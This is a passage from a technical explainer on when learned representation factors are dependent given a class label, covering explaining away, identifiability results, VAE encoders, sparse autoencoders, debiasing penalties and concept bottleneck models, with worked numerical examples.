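Salgado and colleagues warn that even then, the method assumes no two influences cancel out. Exact cancellation is very unlikely in theory, but near-cancellation can look the same in a small sample. Hidden common causes can also create false connections, so Salgado and colleagues treat the diagrams they find as hypotheses.

The test can also miss real causes, particularly if they are correlated from the start. Suppose two causes are each present half the time and agree 90% of the time, and either one is enough to produce Y. They share about 0.53 bits before we know Y but less than 0.01 bits on average afterwards. The dependence falls, so the test rejects both. In general,

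I(z1;z2|Y) − I(z1;z2) = I(z1;Y|z2) − I(z1;Y)

so the dependence rises only if z1 tells us more about Y once we know z2. Two causes that largely duplicate each other fail this condition. If the correlation exists only because both causes vary between environments, testing within one environment would remove it.

Multiplicative effects can also hide the dependence between two causes. In the spam filter where the effects multiply, a test on flagged emails alone would find no dependence, but a test that also covers the other emails could detect it. With more than two classes, even testing every class may not reveal the dependence.

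Dependence between causes sometimes appears only in groups of three or more. If the label Y is 1 when an odd number of three fair bits are 1, any two of the bits are independent given Y. The pairwise test would therefore find no dependence, and the result would wrongly imply that Y has at most one cause.

If Y has only one cause, there is no second cause to test it against. Lu and colleagues consider this case very unlikely in practice and suggest using an existing algorithm to build a small causal diagram around Y. They also describe a shortcut for factors that are independent given Y and E, which is to examine each factor separately and determine which of ten possible diagrams connects it to Y and E.

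The dependence becomes harder to detect as the number of factors grows. For the photographs in VLCS, Lu and colleagues used 50 factors and five classes. If those factors were independent overall, the dependence given the class could average at most about 0.09 bits per pair. Testing all 1,225 pairs at the usual 5% false alarm rate would also produce about 61 false alarms even if none were dependent. When signals are weak, Lu and colleagues suggest testing the doubtful factor against all the other causes and accepting it if it depends on more than half of them.

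### Later work on recovery and on choosing causes

Research since iCaRL has clarified how much a method must assume. Bing, Wahl and colleagues (2023) proved in *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* that invariance across environments alone isn't enough to recover causal variables. According to *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle* (2024), factors that no invariance applies to generally can't be recovered, but they can be recovered as a group if they are independent of the invariant factors and the representation loses no information about the input.

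Factors that influence one another are especially difficult to recover. In an example from *Causal Representation Learning from Multiple Distributions* (2024), two of five causally linked factors can be recovered individually, but the other three can be recovered only as mixtures with some of their neighbours. One result in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* (2026) again assumes that the factors are independent within each environment. Its proof compares 2n + 1 environments for n factors, or 21 for ten.

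Other researchers have kept NF-iVAE's prior. *Algorithmic Identification of Essential Exogenous Nodes for Causal Sufficiency in Brain Networks* (2024) applies the model to hidden variables in brain networks. *Multi-Instance Causal Representation Learning for Instance Label Prediction and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to data that comes in groups, such as the cells in one tissue sample. Each group serves as an environment, so the required k + 1 combinations are easier to find. This paper's method separates causal from noncausal factors using the groups' labels instead of the pairwise test.

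Some newer methods can assess a factor without comparing it to another factor. *Should Bias be Eliminated?* (2025) selects the learned factors whose distribution, for a given class, is the same in every environment. These stable factors may include effects of the class as well as causes.

*Causal-Driven Feature Evaluation for Cross-Domain Image Classification* (2026) scores each segment of a representation by how necessary and how sufficient it is for the prediction. It replaces either the segment or the rest of the representation with random values, much as O'Shaughnessy and colleagues replaced one factor at a time. This approach suits a classifier's label particularly well because anyone with access to the classifier can change a factor, rerun the classifier and see whether the label changes, whereas nobody can rerun the process that gave a photograph its true class.

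## Why can learned factors show a different pattern from the true ones?

A model can reproduce its data perfectly from independent factors and still have learned the wrong factors. Given the label, its factors may then be more or less dependent than the true ones, or even independent. This can happen in the auction example if beauty and historical value are continuous scores rather than qualities that a painting either has or lacks.

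### Two descriptions of the same paintings

Suppose the beauty score, B, and the historical value score, H, are independent, and each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A painting sells if B + H is positive. We can also describe each painting by two other scores:

S = (B + H)/√2

T = (B − H)/√2

S is the painting's overall appeal, and T is how far that appeal leans towards beauty rather than history. Dividing by √2 keeps both variances at 1.

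The paintings form a round cloud when plotted with B and H as the axes. S and T are the same axes turned by 45 degrees. A round cloud looks the same from every angle, so S and T are also independent normal scores with mean 0 and variance 1. A decoder can calculate B and H from S and T, so either pair can generate the same paintings.

The label depends only on whether S is positive. Among the sold paintings, the variance of S falls from 1 to 1 − 2/π, or about 0.36, because only the positive half of its distribution remains. T keeps its variance of 1 and stays independent of S, so the mutual information between S and T given the label is 0 bits.

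By contrast, B and H have a correlation of −1/(π − 1), or about −0.47, within each class, as we calculated earlier. Their covariance within a class is half the difference between the variances of S and T, and fixing the label reduces only the variance of S.

To find the dependence in bits, we can subtract what each score reveals about the label alone from what they reveal together. Together they determine the label, which is one bit. If we know only that a painting's beauty is b, it sells if H is above −b. The probability of this is Φ(b), where Φ is the normal cumulative distribution function. Across all paintings, Φ(B) is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, and the average uncertainty left about the label works out at ½ log2(e), or about 0.72 bits. Beauty alone therefore provides about 0.28 bits, and so does historical value. This gives

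I(B;H|Y) = 1 − 2 × [1 − ½ log2(e)] = log2(e) − 1 ≈ 0.44 bits

We can also turn the axes only part of the way:

| Axes turned by | First factor's information about the label | Second factor's information | Correlation given the label | Dependence given the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° (B and H) | 0.28 | 0.28 | −0.47 | 0.44 |
| 22.5° | 0.60 | 0.07 | −0.35 | 0.33 |
| 45° (S and T) | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

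Every row describes the same paintings and the same classifier. If we keep turning to 90 degrees, the factors become H and −B, and the full 0.44 bits return with a positive correlation.

### Which pair the explainer learns

With one causal factor, the generative causal explainer learns S as α and T as β. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues proved that, for a single straight boundary, the best α moves points straight across it and the best β moves them along it. In the auction, that boundary is the line B + H = 0. S and T are independent given the label, even though beauty and historical value are not.

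Their proof also shows that only the influence term, I(α;Y), determines this choice. It is 0.28 bits if α is beauty and one bit if α is S. The data term is equally high for every pair of perpendicular directions of the right length, because each pair reproduces the same round cloud.

If both factors are causal, rotating them doesn't change the influence term either, because I(α;Y) measures how much information they jointly carry about Y. It is one bit in every row of the table. The explainer could therefore return a pair with 0.44 bits of dependence, a pair with none, or anything in between, with the same score. The same is true for other classifiers, as long as the factors follow the round normal distribution that the explainer uses. The objective therefore doesn't determine whether two causal factors, like those for the clothing pictures, explain each other away.

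### Why independence doesn't fix the axes

This problem also arises with distributions other than the normal. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that for any set of two or more independent continuous factors, infinitely many other sets have the same distribution, even though every new factor depends on all the old ones. To build one, we can convert each factor to a normal score by matching percentiles, rotate the scores, and convert them back. The data alone is therefore not enough to identify which set produced it.

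Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets, using six methods meant to separate the factors. They found that the random starting point and the training settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to pick out the good models without knowing the true factors.

Later work has not overturned the theorem. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) repeats that, without additional structure, the data generally don't determine the factors. Recent research has looked for additional structure that is enough to determine them.

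### How a diagonal encoder can favour some axes

For each image, a variational autoencoder's encoder produces a normal distribution over the values of each factor. Most versions use a diagonal encoder, which treats the factors as independent given the image. Engineers usually choose it because it is easy to compute.

Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, proved that rotating the factors doesn't change the usual objective if the encoder can rotate with them. A diagonal encoder can't match every rotation. It can use low variance for directions that change the image a lot and high variance for directions that change it little, but only if those directions line up with its own factors. Rolínek and colleagues showed that this pushes the decoder towards factors that change the image in perpendicular directions.

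In the auction so far, every direction changes the painting by the same amount, so a diagonal encoder works equally well whichever directions it uses. Suppose instead that a unit of beauty changes the picture twice as much as a unit of historical value, in a perpendicular direction. The encoder then loses nothing if it uses B and H. If it uses S and T, the errors in the two factors are correlated, and ignoring this correlation loses about 0.32 bits per painting when the pictures contain little noise. (The squared effects on the picture are 4 and 1 for B and H, and 2.5 each for S and T, so the loss is ½ log2(2.5 × 2.5/4).) Of these two pairs, training an ordinary variational autoencoder would favor B and H, which have 0.44 bits of dependence.

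The explainer's influence term has the opposite effect, because choosing S instead of B as α adds 0.72 bits to I(α;Y). O'Shaughnessy and colleagues set λ to 0.05 for the digits. At that value, the encoder's 0.32-bit penalty would count for only 0.016 bits if both terms use the same units, so the explainer would still choose S.

A diagonal encoder can favour axes other than the true ones. Allen (2024), in *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation*, proves that if the data are a linear function of normal factors, such an encoder fixes the learned factors up to order and sign. The theorem requires each perpendicular direction the model finds to change the data by a different amount. If beauty and historical value changed the picture in overlapping ways, the model would find a different pair of independent factors, whose effects are perpendicular. Allen doesn't count this as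 a failure, since the original factors and a rotated set produce the same data. However, the two sets can differ in how strongly their factors depend on each other once we know the label.

In *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026) tested how much the diagonal encoder matters by replacing it with a more flexible one in a β-VAE, a variational autoencoder with an adjustable penalty that keeps its factors close to the prior. They scored each model on a scale where 1 means every learned factor helps to predict only one true factor. The average score over ten runs fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites, a set of simple shapes, and from 0.53 to 0.18 on 3DShapes, a set of coloured objects in a room. Allen also compared diagonal and full encoders on dSprites. With a diagonal encoder, the factors generally became better separated as the penalty increased,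 but with a full one there was no clear trend.

Diagonal encoders help, but not reliably. Even the higher scores are well below 1, and the ordinary β-VAE's scores on 3DShapes had a standard deviation of 0.30 across runs.

### Other ways to fix the axes

Simon and colleagues also prove that the data can determine independent factors, up to order and rescaling, under three conditions. The factors must change the data in perpendicular directions everywhere, at most one of them can be normally distributed, and any interaction between their effects must be visible when they vary one at a time. The auction fails the second condition because both scores are normal.

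A second theorem doesn't assume that the factors are independent, but it requires every combination of factor values to be possible. Simon and colleagues tested both theorems by training 720 models on simulated data with three, six or nine factors. Models trained with a penalty for non-perpendicular directions recovered the factors much better than models without it, and did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones.

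Clusters in the data can also fix the axes. *Identifiability of deep generative models without auxiliary information* proves this for a mixture of normal distributions if the factors are independent within each cluster and their variances change by different proportions between two of the clusters. For example, suppose both scores have variance 1 among old paintings, but among new ones beauty has variance 4 and historical value still has variance 1. Turning the axes by 45 degrees would keep the factors independent among the old paintings but make them correlated among the new ones. The theorem also requires the decoder to be built from linear pieces, as many neural networks are.

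The method in *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure* first recovers the factors as a group, then separates them by assuming that they are independent and that each affects only some parts of the data (sparsity). If beauty affected only the brushwork and historical value only the signature, for instance, each factor in a rotated pair would affect both, which would distinguish that pair from the true factors.

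These conditions concern the factors' distribution and their effects on the data, not what the factors mean to a person, so a model can satisfy them with factors that nobody has a name for.

### Do factors need a meaning to explain each other away?

Factors can explain each other away without corresponding to meaningful features. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues doubted that their learned factors would show this dependence because they didn't expect them to be meaningful. But when we rotate the auction's axes by 22.5 degrees, the new factors share 0.33 bits of information given the label, even though they match no quality a buyer would name.

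The two-class result guarantees this kind of dependence between any two exactly independent factors that each carry information about a two-class label, regardless of what the factors represent. This includes the explainer's own factors in the images it generates, because the program draws them independently.

What the factors mean can still affect the size and sign of their dependence, and which of them carry the information about the label, because choosing meaningful factors amounts to choosing particular axes. In the auction, beauty and historical value happen to be the axes with the most dependence. S and T show none, yet they could be just as meaningful to a dealer who thinks about a painting's overall appeal (S) and whether it would suit a decorator or a museum (T).

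O'Shaughnessy and colleagues were therefore right that learned factors might not fit the pattern, but a lack of meaning isn't the reason. With a two-class label, the dependence can disappear because one factor carries all the information about the label, or because the factors aren't truly independent. The explainer is designed to produce the first case when it has one causal factor, as it did for the network that distinguishes 3s from 8s. With three or more classes, as in the network that classifies clothes, independent factors can also stay independent within every class even though they influence the label.

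### Factors that are only roughly independent

Learned factors can look independent during training but still be correlated in use. Many training methods encourage independence among values sampled from the encoder's distributions, but people usually use the means of those distributions as the representation.

Locatello and colleagues found that as they increased the pressure towards independence, the total correlation of the random values generally fell, but that of the averages generally rose. The only clear exception was DIP-VAE-I, a method that directly penalises correlation between the averages.

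A positive correlation between factors can hide explaining away. Suppose B and H have an overall correlation of r, with everything else in the auction unchanged. Their covariance among the sold paintings is then

r − (1 + r)/π

This is zero when r = 1/(π − 1), or about 0.47, so an overall correlation of that size cancels the negative correlation that comes from fixing the label. Some dependence remains because the distribution among sold paintings is no longer normal, but measuring only the correlation would not reveal it.

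Two factors that are uncorrelated within each class may still interact in the classifier. They may have been positively correlated to begin with, and conditioning on the label removed the correlation. To distinguish this from a lack of interaction, we also have to measure the overall dependence using the same values.

### Features that shrink to one point per class

Some researchers take their learned factors from the classifier itself, usually from the last layer before it chooses a label. In 2020, Vardan Papyan, X.Y. Han and David Donoho reported that in many image classifiers, if training continues after the classifier gets every training image right, this layer's features for training images in the same class move towards a single point. They called this effect neural collapse.

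If the collapse were complete, no feature could vary within a class, so no two features could be dependent given the label. But with two equally common classes, any two features that differ between the classes would share one bit of information overall and none given the label, which is the opposite of explaining away.

The features in a classifier's last layer could show no dependence within a class, even if the colour and lighting of the original images were strongly dependent there. This is possible even though the classifier calculates the label from these features. By the last layer, the network has discarded almost everything about the image except its class, so each feature is close to a copy of the label.

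In practice, the collapse is never quite complete, which makes the dependence hard to interpret. If the features shrink towards the centre of their class by the same proportion, their correlation and mutual information within the class stay the same. A correlation of −0.47 would still be −0.47 after the spread had shrunk a thousandfold. But a little measurement noise can hide this correlation. If the noise is independent and has ten times the standard deviation of the remaining spread, the measured correlation falls to about −0.005.

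Papyan, Han and Donoho measured the collapse on training images. New images of the same class usually keep more of their spread, so the dependence between two features can differ between training images and new ones.

### Features that mix concepts

Researchers often study language models with sparse autoencoders, which turn a model's internal activity into a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They hope each feature will represent one concept. *From Isolation to Entanglement* (Mueller, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested this using concepts known in advance.

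They generated 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each one for four concepts: voice (active or passive), tense, sentiment and subject area. They could control how often two concept values appeared together, such as positive sentiment and science. They then trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on the activity of two small language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

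When Mueller and colleagues only observed the features, they found that most features helped to predict just one concept, but most concepts were spread over many features. A simple classifier generally needed about ten features to predict a concept as well as it could.

This splitting can create dependence unrelated to explaining away. Suppose one feature responds to cheerful news stories and another to cheerful fantasy stories. The two are rarely active in the same sentence, so they are negatively dependent even before we fix a label. We could mistake this dependence for explaining away between two concepts, when both features represent parts of the same concept.

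The results were worse when Mueller and colleagues changed the features. For each concept value, they found the feature most closely correlated with it and set that feature to five times its highest value in the training data. They measured how much each concept changed in the model's final layer. Their selectivity score divides the effect on the intended concept value by the sum of the effects on the other concepts' values.

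Average selectivity ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of autoencoder, both models, and weak and strong correlation between the concepts in training. At a typical score of 0.29, the unintended effects add up to about three and a half times the intended one. That total covers seven to nine other concept values, so most of the individual side effects could still be smaller than the intended change. Some features scored much higher than average, up to 1.29.

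Each feature shifted several concepts by itself. When Mueller and colleagues changed two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 between the predicted and actual changes. The side effects therefore didn't come from interactions between features.

A feature can be a good indicator of a concept and still be a poor way to change that concept alone. Mueller and colleagues point to earlier evidence that the features that best detect a concept in a model's input are mostly different from the ones that control it in the output. So when we look for explaining away, the dependence we observe between two features may involve different concepts from the ones we affect by changing those features. For example, if changing a "sentiment" feature also changes the tense, and a classifier's label then changes, we can't tell which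 concept was responsible.

The study covers only four concepts in artificially generated sentences, and it doesn't measure how dependent the features are once a label is fixed. But changing one feature often changed several concepts, even under favourable conditions, with a few clearly defined concepts and a correct label for every sentence.

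## When should factors be independent within each class instead?

Factors should be independent within each class if the class produces them and nothing else connects them. Handwriting is the standard example. *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing et al., 2012) describes a person who decides to write a 7 and then makes the hand movements that produce the image. The class is then a cause of the image, and a classifier has to infer the cause from its effect.

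Suppose someone writes a hundred 8s and a hundred 3s. An 8 should have two closed loops, and a 3 should leave both open. The writer gets each loop wrong one time in ten, and a mistake in one loop doesn't make a mistake in the other more likely.

| | Both closed | Only upper closed | Only lower closed | Neither closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8s | 81 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 3s | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 |
| All digits | 82 | 18 | 18 | 82 |

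The lower loop is closed in 90% of the 8s and 10% of the 3s, whatever the upper loop looks like. But across all 200 digits, it is closed in 82% of those with a closed upper loop and 18% of those with an open one. The loops share about 0.32 bits of information overall and none within a class, which is the reverse of the auction.

### A label computed from the image

A classifier's label is an effect of the image, so we might expect the loops to explain each other away once we know the label. Whether they do depends on how accurate the classifier is.

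Suppose the classifier always identifies the digit the writer intended, using other details of the strokes when the loops are misleading. Sorting the digits by label then gives the same two groups as sorting them by true class, so the loops are independent given the label.

Suppose a cruder classifier answers "8" whenever at least one loop is closed. It labels 118 of the 200 digits "8". If one of these has an open upper loop, its lower loop must be closed, but if its upper loop is closed, the lower one has an 82% chance of being closed. Explaining away therefore occurs again, though the dependence between the loops averages only about 0.02 bits over the two labels.

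We can limit how much dependence the errors create. Let C be the true class, Y the classifier's label, and A and B two factors that are independent given C. Learning C along with B can't reduce what we know about A, so

I(A;B|Y) ≤ I(A;C|Y) + I(A;B|C,Y)

I(A;C|Y) can't exceed H(C|Y), the uncertainty about the true class given the label. I(A;B|C,Y) can't exceed H(Y|C), because A and B are independent given C, so only conditioning on Y as well can make them dependent. For two equally common classes and a classifier that is wrong 1% of the time in each, the sum of the two terms is at most about 0.16 bits. This limit falls to zero as the error rate does.

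This undermines O'Shaughnessy and colleagues' assumption that the factors are independent overall. If a generative model treated the two loops as independent factors, half of its digits would have exactly one closed loop, compared with 18% of real digits.

A different choice of factors restores independence. We can describe each digit by the intended class, whether the writer made a mistake in the upper loop, and whether they made one in the lower loop. These three factors are independent, and together they determine both loops. An accurate label depends only on the intended class, so the factors don't explain each other away. The generative causal explainer may have learned something similar for its 3s and 8s, since one causal factor turned one digit into the other.

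### Intentions and annotations

Researchers disagree about whether the class comes first in standard image datasets. *Visual Causal Feature Learning* (2014) treats handwritten digit images as the cause of their labels, because people assigned the labels after looking at the images. In its example, the label records whether an observer answers yes when asked if the image contains a 7.

Schölkopf and colleagues' argument suggests testing whether images cause labels or classes cause images by checking whether extra unlabelled images help a classifier learn. If images cause labels, the extra images shouldn't help, because the distribution of images should contain no information about how labels depend on them. If classes cause images, the extra images can help, for example by revealing clusters that correspond to classes. Lu and colleagues note that unlabelled images do often help in practice,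 which supports the view that classes cause images.

The two views are compatible if we distinguish the true class from the recorded one. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* (2020) puts both in one causal diagram, in which the true class produces the features and an annotator then uses them to choose a label. Lu and colleagues suggest that hidden factors cause both the image and the label. They add that if labelling errors are rare, the label can stand in for those hidden factors, and we can treat it as a cause of the image. The accurate classifier's label can stand in for the writer's intention for the same reason.

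### Using a class to recover the factors

If factors are independent within each class, a model can use the classes to find them. This is the idea behind iVAE, the variational autoencoder from *Variational Autoencoders and Nonlinear ICA*. Besides the data, iVAE needs an extra observed variable, u, such as a class label or the time of a recording. Its prior is

p(z|u) = ∏i [Qi(zi) / Zi(u)] exp[Σj Ti,j(zi) λi,j(u)]

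Each factor zi has its own term in the product, so the factors are independent once we know u. The quantities T and their weights λ play the same roles as in Lu and colleagues' prior, except that each quantity in T now depends on a single factor. Zi(u) makes the probabilities add up to one.

The factors can be identified because the weights change. In the example of old and new paintings, turning the axes kept the factors independent in one group but made them correlated in the other. Requiring the factors to be independent in every group therefore rules out the turned axes.

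The theorem behind iVAE, like the one for Lu and colleagues' model, requires u to take more values than there are quantities describing the factors. Two factors, each described by its value and its square, give four quantities and need at least five classes, so a two-class label isn't enough. The ten digits are enough for at most four such factors.

Every factor's distribution also has to change with u. If the slant of someone's handwriting doesn't depend on which digit they write, the theorem doesn't guarantee that iVAE will recover it. iVAE also can't separate normally distributed factors if only their averages differ between classes, because rotated factors then fit the data equally well.

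In its main simulation, iVAE received five observed variables that a neural network had computed from five hidden factors. The data came in 40 time segments of 1,000 samples, and u was the segment number. The average correlation between the true factors and the matching learned ones was above 95%. An ordinary variational autoencoder and two variants designed to separate factors all failed to recover them. The simulated factors were independent within each segment by design, so this result doesn't tell us what happens when they aren't. (The published paper also extended the theorem to discrete data, but a later correction withdrew that claim because of an error in the proof.)

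A class label can serve as u if it records something that came before the factors, such as the digit a writer intended or a patient's disease. It is a poor choice if the factors caused it. Suppose the factors are independent overall and the label has two classes. If two factors influence the label, they are dependent within at least one class, which contradicts iVAE's prior. If only one does, the other factors have the same distribution in both classes, so the label gives iVAE no way to tell those factors apart. The first problem arose in Lu and colleagues' experiment with two causes, which iVAE failed to recover. A time index avoids this difficulty because nothing in a recording can affect when someone made it.

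### Training a classifier to ignore something

Some training methods penalize dependence to stop a classifier from using an irrelevant feature. The penalty can apply to all the data together or within each class, and the right choice depends on the causal structure of the data.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, compare two kinds of review. In one case, a model predicts a film review's star rating from its text, and the film's genre shouldn't affect the prediction. The reviewer formed an opinion before writing the text, so the rating is a cause of the text. Veitch and colleagues prove that, in this case, if changing the genre doesn't change a model's predictions, those predictions must be independent of genre among reviews with the same rating.

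In the other case, a model predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, and the review's sentiment shouldn't affect the prediction. Here the text affects the votes. If sentiment and votes are related because of a common cause, such as the type of product, the prediction should be independent of sentiment across all reviews. If they are related only because of how the reviews were selected, the prediction should instead be independent of sentiment among reviews with the same number of votes.

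These conditions are necessary but not sufficient, because observing a factor is different from setting it. Fawkes and Evans (2023) show in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that a predictor's conditional independence from a feature implies nothing about how often its output would stay the same if that feature changed.

*Conditional Adversarial Debiasing* (Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues, 2021) penalises dependence with the label held fixed. One of its examples is a driver assistance system that estimates the risk of aquaplaning. Photographing dangerous conditions on a public road would be unsafe, so all the dangerous examples come from a test facility. The background therefore predicts danger in the training data but not on public roads.

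Their argument for fixing the label is short. Let S be the relevant signal (the standing water), B the irrelevant feature (the background) and L the correct label. In the simplest case,

B = a S + noise and L = c S

A perfect classifier outputs L, whose covariance with B is a × c × the variance of S. This isn't zero, so a penalty on overall dependence between the output and B would penalize even a perfect classifier. Within each class, the perfect classifier's output is constant and therefore independent of B, so a penalty on dependence within each class would be zero.

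The experiments support this. Reimers and colleagues made tiny images of crosses and squares. In training, every cross was green and every square was violet, but in testing shape and colour were unrelated. The table shows average test accuracy over 100 random starting points:

| | No penalty | Four earlier methods | Three penalties within each class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task: recognise the shape | 0.819 | 0.736 to 0.771 | 0.840 to 0.854 |
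| Task: recognise the colour | 0.791 | 0.750 to 0.837 | 0.867 to 0.871 |

Another comparison changed only whether the penalty held the label fixed. With mutual information as the measure of dependence, holding the label fixed raised accuracy from 0.583 to 0.840 on shapes and from 0.833 to 0.871 on colours.

The gains were smaller on photographs of cats and dogs, where the irrelevant feature was dark or light fur. When 10% of the dogs and 90% of the cats in training had dark fur, accuracy was 0.801 with the penalty within each class, 0.800 with no penalty and 0.759 with the same penalty applied overall. With the proportions reversed, the figures were 0.791, 0.773 and 0.757. When every dog had one fur colour and every cat the other, the penalty within each class made little difference, as we should expect, because fur colour didn't vary within either class.

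So the case against the overall penalty is stronger than the case for a penalty within each class. The method also assumes that the irrelevant feature has no effect on the correct label. Reimers and colleagues say that their model doesn't fit a system that predicts absence from work, because an employee's sex can affect the chance of being absent. If the correct label depended on both S and B, explaining away could make an accurate representation of S dependent on B within a class, and the penalty would discourage that dependence.

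### Fixing a factor's own value

In *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021) also penalise conditional dependence, but they don't condition on a common effect of the factors. They wanted to learn factors that are correlated in the training data, such as being male and smiling in a set of photographs, without relying on the correlation.

Their method requires labels for the true factors, s1 and s2, and learns a separate part of the representation for each, z1 and z2. It then asks for

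I(z1;z2|s1) = 0 and I(z1;z2|s2) = 0

If the men in the photographs smile more often than the women, the parts of the representation for "male" (z1) and "smiling" (z2) should be dependent overall, since accurate learned factors will be as correlated as the true ones. But once we know whether someone is male, z1 should give no further information about z2.

To apply the penalty, the method randomly swaps the z2 parts of representations among images that share a value of s1. A second network learns to distinguish the swapped representations from the originals, and the encoder learns to prevent this.

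Funke and colleagues first tested the idea on two normally distributed factors with a correlation of 0.8, observed with some noise. The table shows how much of the factors' variance each model explained:

| | Training data, correlation 0.8 | Test data, correlation 0 |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 91.9% | 87.6% |
| z1 and z2 independent overall | 69.8% | 65.0% |
| z1 and z2 independent given s1, and given s2 | 90.9% | 90.9% |

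The model without a penalty used each measurement to correct the noise in the other, which stopped working when the correlation disappeared. Requiring overall independence was much worse. Funke and colleagues prove that if the true factors are dependent, two independent learned factors can't both contain all the information about the true factors they represent.

In the face photographs used for training, most men were smiling and most women were not. The model without a penalty got 49% of the unsmiling men wrong, compared with 25% for the model with the conditional penalty. The method needs factors with discrete values, such as smiling or not smiling, and takes more computation as the number of factors and values grows.

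This penalty doesn't rule out explaining away. Suppose two learned factors match the two coins in the bell example exactly. If we fix the first coin, its learned factor can't vary, so the two learned factors are independent and the penalty is zero. They still share 0.19 bits of information once we know whether the bell rang.

Adding the bell as a third factor wouldn't change this. The method would test whether the learned factor for the bell is independent of the learned coins once we know whether the bell rang, not whether the coins are independent of each other.

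*Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* bases its definition of a good representation on the same kind of condition. A learned factor for a fruit's shape may carry information about its colour, since banana-shaped fruit is usually yellow. But given the true shape, the learned factor must contain no further information about colour or anything else in the image.

The paper turns this into two scores between 0 and 1. If z is a learned factor, s the matching true factor and x the input, they are

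minimality = I(z;s) / I(z;x)

sufficiency = I(s;z) / I(s;x)

Minimality falls if a learned factor contains anything besides its true factor, and sufficiency falls if it leaves out part of that true factor. A learned factor that matches its true factor exactly scores 1 on both, no matter how strongly the true factors depend on each other, either overall or within a class.

In a simulation with four factors, these were the only scores that consistently behaved as they should when the factors became dependent. A second experiment used 36 encoders trained on each of three image datasets to test whether the scores predicted how accurately a simple classifier could read a factor from a single number in the representation. The link between sufficiency and this accuracy stayed stable as the factors became more dependent, while the link for most older scores weakened sharply. Calculating either score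 requires the true value of every factor, which people rarely have outside artificial datasets.

### Demanding both kinds of independence

Many methods for learning separate factors already encourage independence overall. If we add a penalty for dependence within each class of a two-class label, both penalties can reach zero only if at least one factor in every pair has the same distribution in both classes.

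For the handwritten digits, the learned factors for the two loops could not both differ between 3s and 8s, although the true loops both do. More training data would not help, because the true loops fail the overall condition. Their covariance is 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.16, all of it from the difference between the classes.

In the reviews, where there are two possible ratings, a rating predictor can be independent of genre both overall and within each rating only if the predictor is useless or genre is unrelated to the rating. Veitch and colleagues therefore describe the two conditions as generally incompatible and warn that enforcing the wrong one can discard useful information.

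Losing an association is sometimes acceptable. In the auction, a painting's overall appeal, S, and its leaning towards beauty or history, T, meet both conditions, and the generative causal explainer should find this pair with one causal factor. But with two causal factors and a two-class label, adding the penalty within each class would leave at most one of the two factors connected to the label. With three or more classes, both can stay connected, as Birch's table of 28 cases showed.

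### Models that predict named concepts first

A concept bottleneck model predicts named concepts, such as a bird's wing colour and beak shape, from an image and then predicts the label from those concepts. A user who spots a wrong concept can correct it and see whether the label changes.

The standard version treats the concepts as independent given the image. This differs from independence within a class, because two photographs of the same species can lead to different predictions for every concept. Because the concepts are independent given the image, correcting one doesn't change the others. If the model has missed a bird's black crown, correcting that error doesn't raise the predicted probability of a black throat, even though the two usually occur together.

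Bahadori and Heckerman (2021), in *Debiasing Concept-Based Explanations with Causal Analysis*, start from a causal diagram in which the class comes first. The species influences the concepts, and the concepts influence the image. They add a hidden variable, u, such as the background, which is independent of the species but affects both the image and the concepts that annotators record. If y is the species, d the true concepts and c the recorded ones,

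d = f(y) + noise

c = d + h(u)

In this diagram, recorded concepts can be dependent within a species without explaining away. For example, if green light made a bird's back and tail both look green, annotators might record both as green.

Bahadori and Heckerman found signs of this in CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with annotations for 312 concepts. If the species were the only thing connecting concepts to images, it should generally predict a concept at least as well as the image does. But a model predicted 112 of the concepts better from the image than from the species. The ten with the largest gaps were all colours of the back or upper tail. Bahadori and Heckerman acknowledge that noise in the concepts could also produce this result.

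Their remedy replaces each recorded concept with its average for the species. Since u is independent of the species, its effect on the average is the same for every species, and the method can subtract it. The model then learns to predict these averages from images, and the species from the predicted averages. Averaging also removes all variation within a species from the training targets, including any dependence between concepts, whatever its source.

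The method relies on the true species being independent of the background, but a classifier's label might depend on the background. If the classifier tends to label images with green leaves "parrot", averaging the concepts over the images it labels "parrot" would keep the effect of the leaves.

Other concept bottleneck models represent the dependence instead of removing it. Autoregressive versions predict the concepts in a fixed order, each from the earlier ones, so correcting a concept directly updates only later concepts. Stochastic versions use a joint normal distribution over the concepts' underlying scores, but can only approximate the effect of a correction.

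Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, introduces a hidden type for each image. In one example, people who wear earrings are more likely to wear a necklace because both are typical of someone who has dressed up. Among people who have dressed up, knowing whether someone wears earrings doesn't help predict whether they wear a necklace. The concepts are independent given the image and the hidden type, but dependent when the type is unknown.

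Correcting one item also changes the predictions for other items. Suppose the model assigns a 50% chance that a person is dressed up. Dressed-up people wear each item three-quarters of the time, and others wear each a quarter of the time, so the chance of a necklace starts at 50%. If a user confirms that the person is wearing earrings, the chance that the person is dressed up rises to 75%, and the chance of a necklace rises to 0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25, or 62.5%. The calculation is exact and needs only one multiplication per hidden type for each correction.

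On CUB, Park's model predicted the species correctly 72.4% of the time, compared with 69.9% for the best stochastic version and 67.3% for a standard model that also uses yes-or-no concepts. The improvement was about half a point or less on three other datasets, but corrections helped Park's model most on all four datasets.

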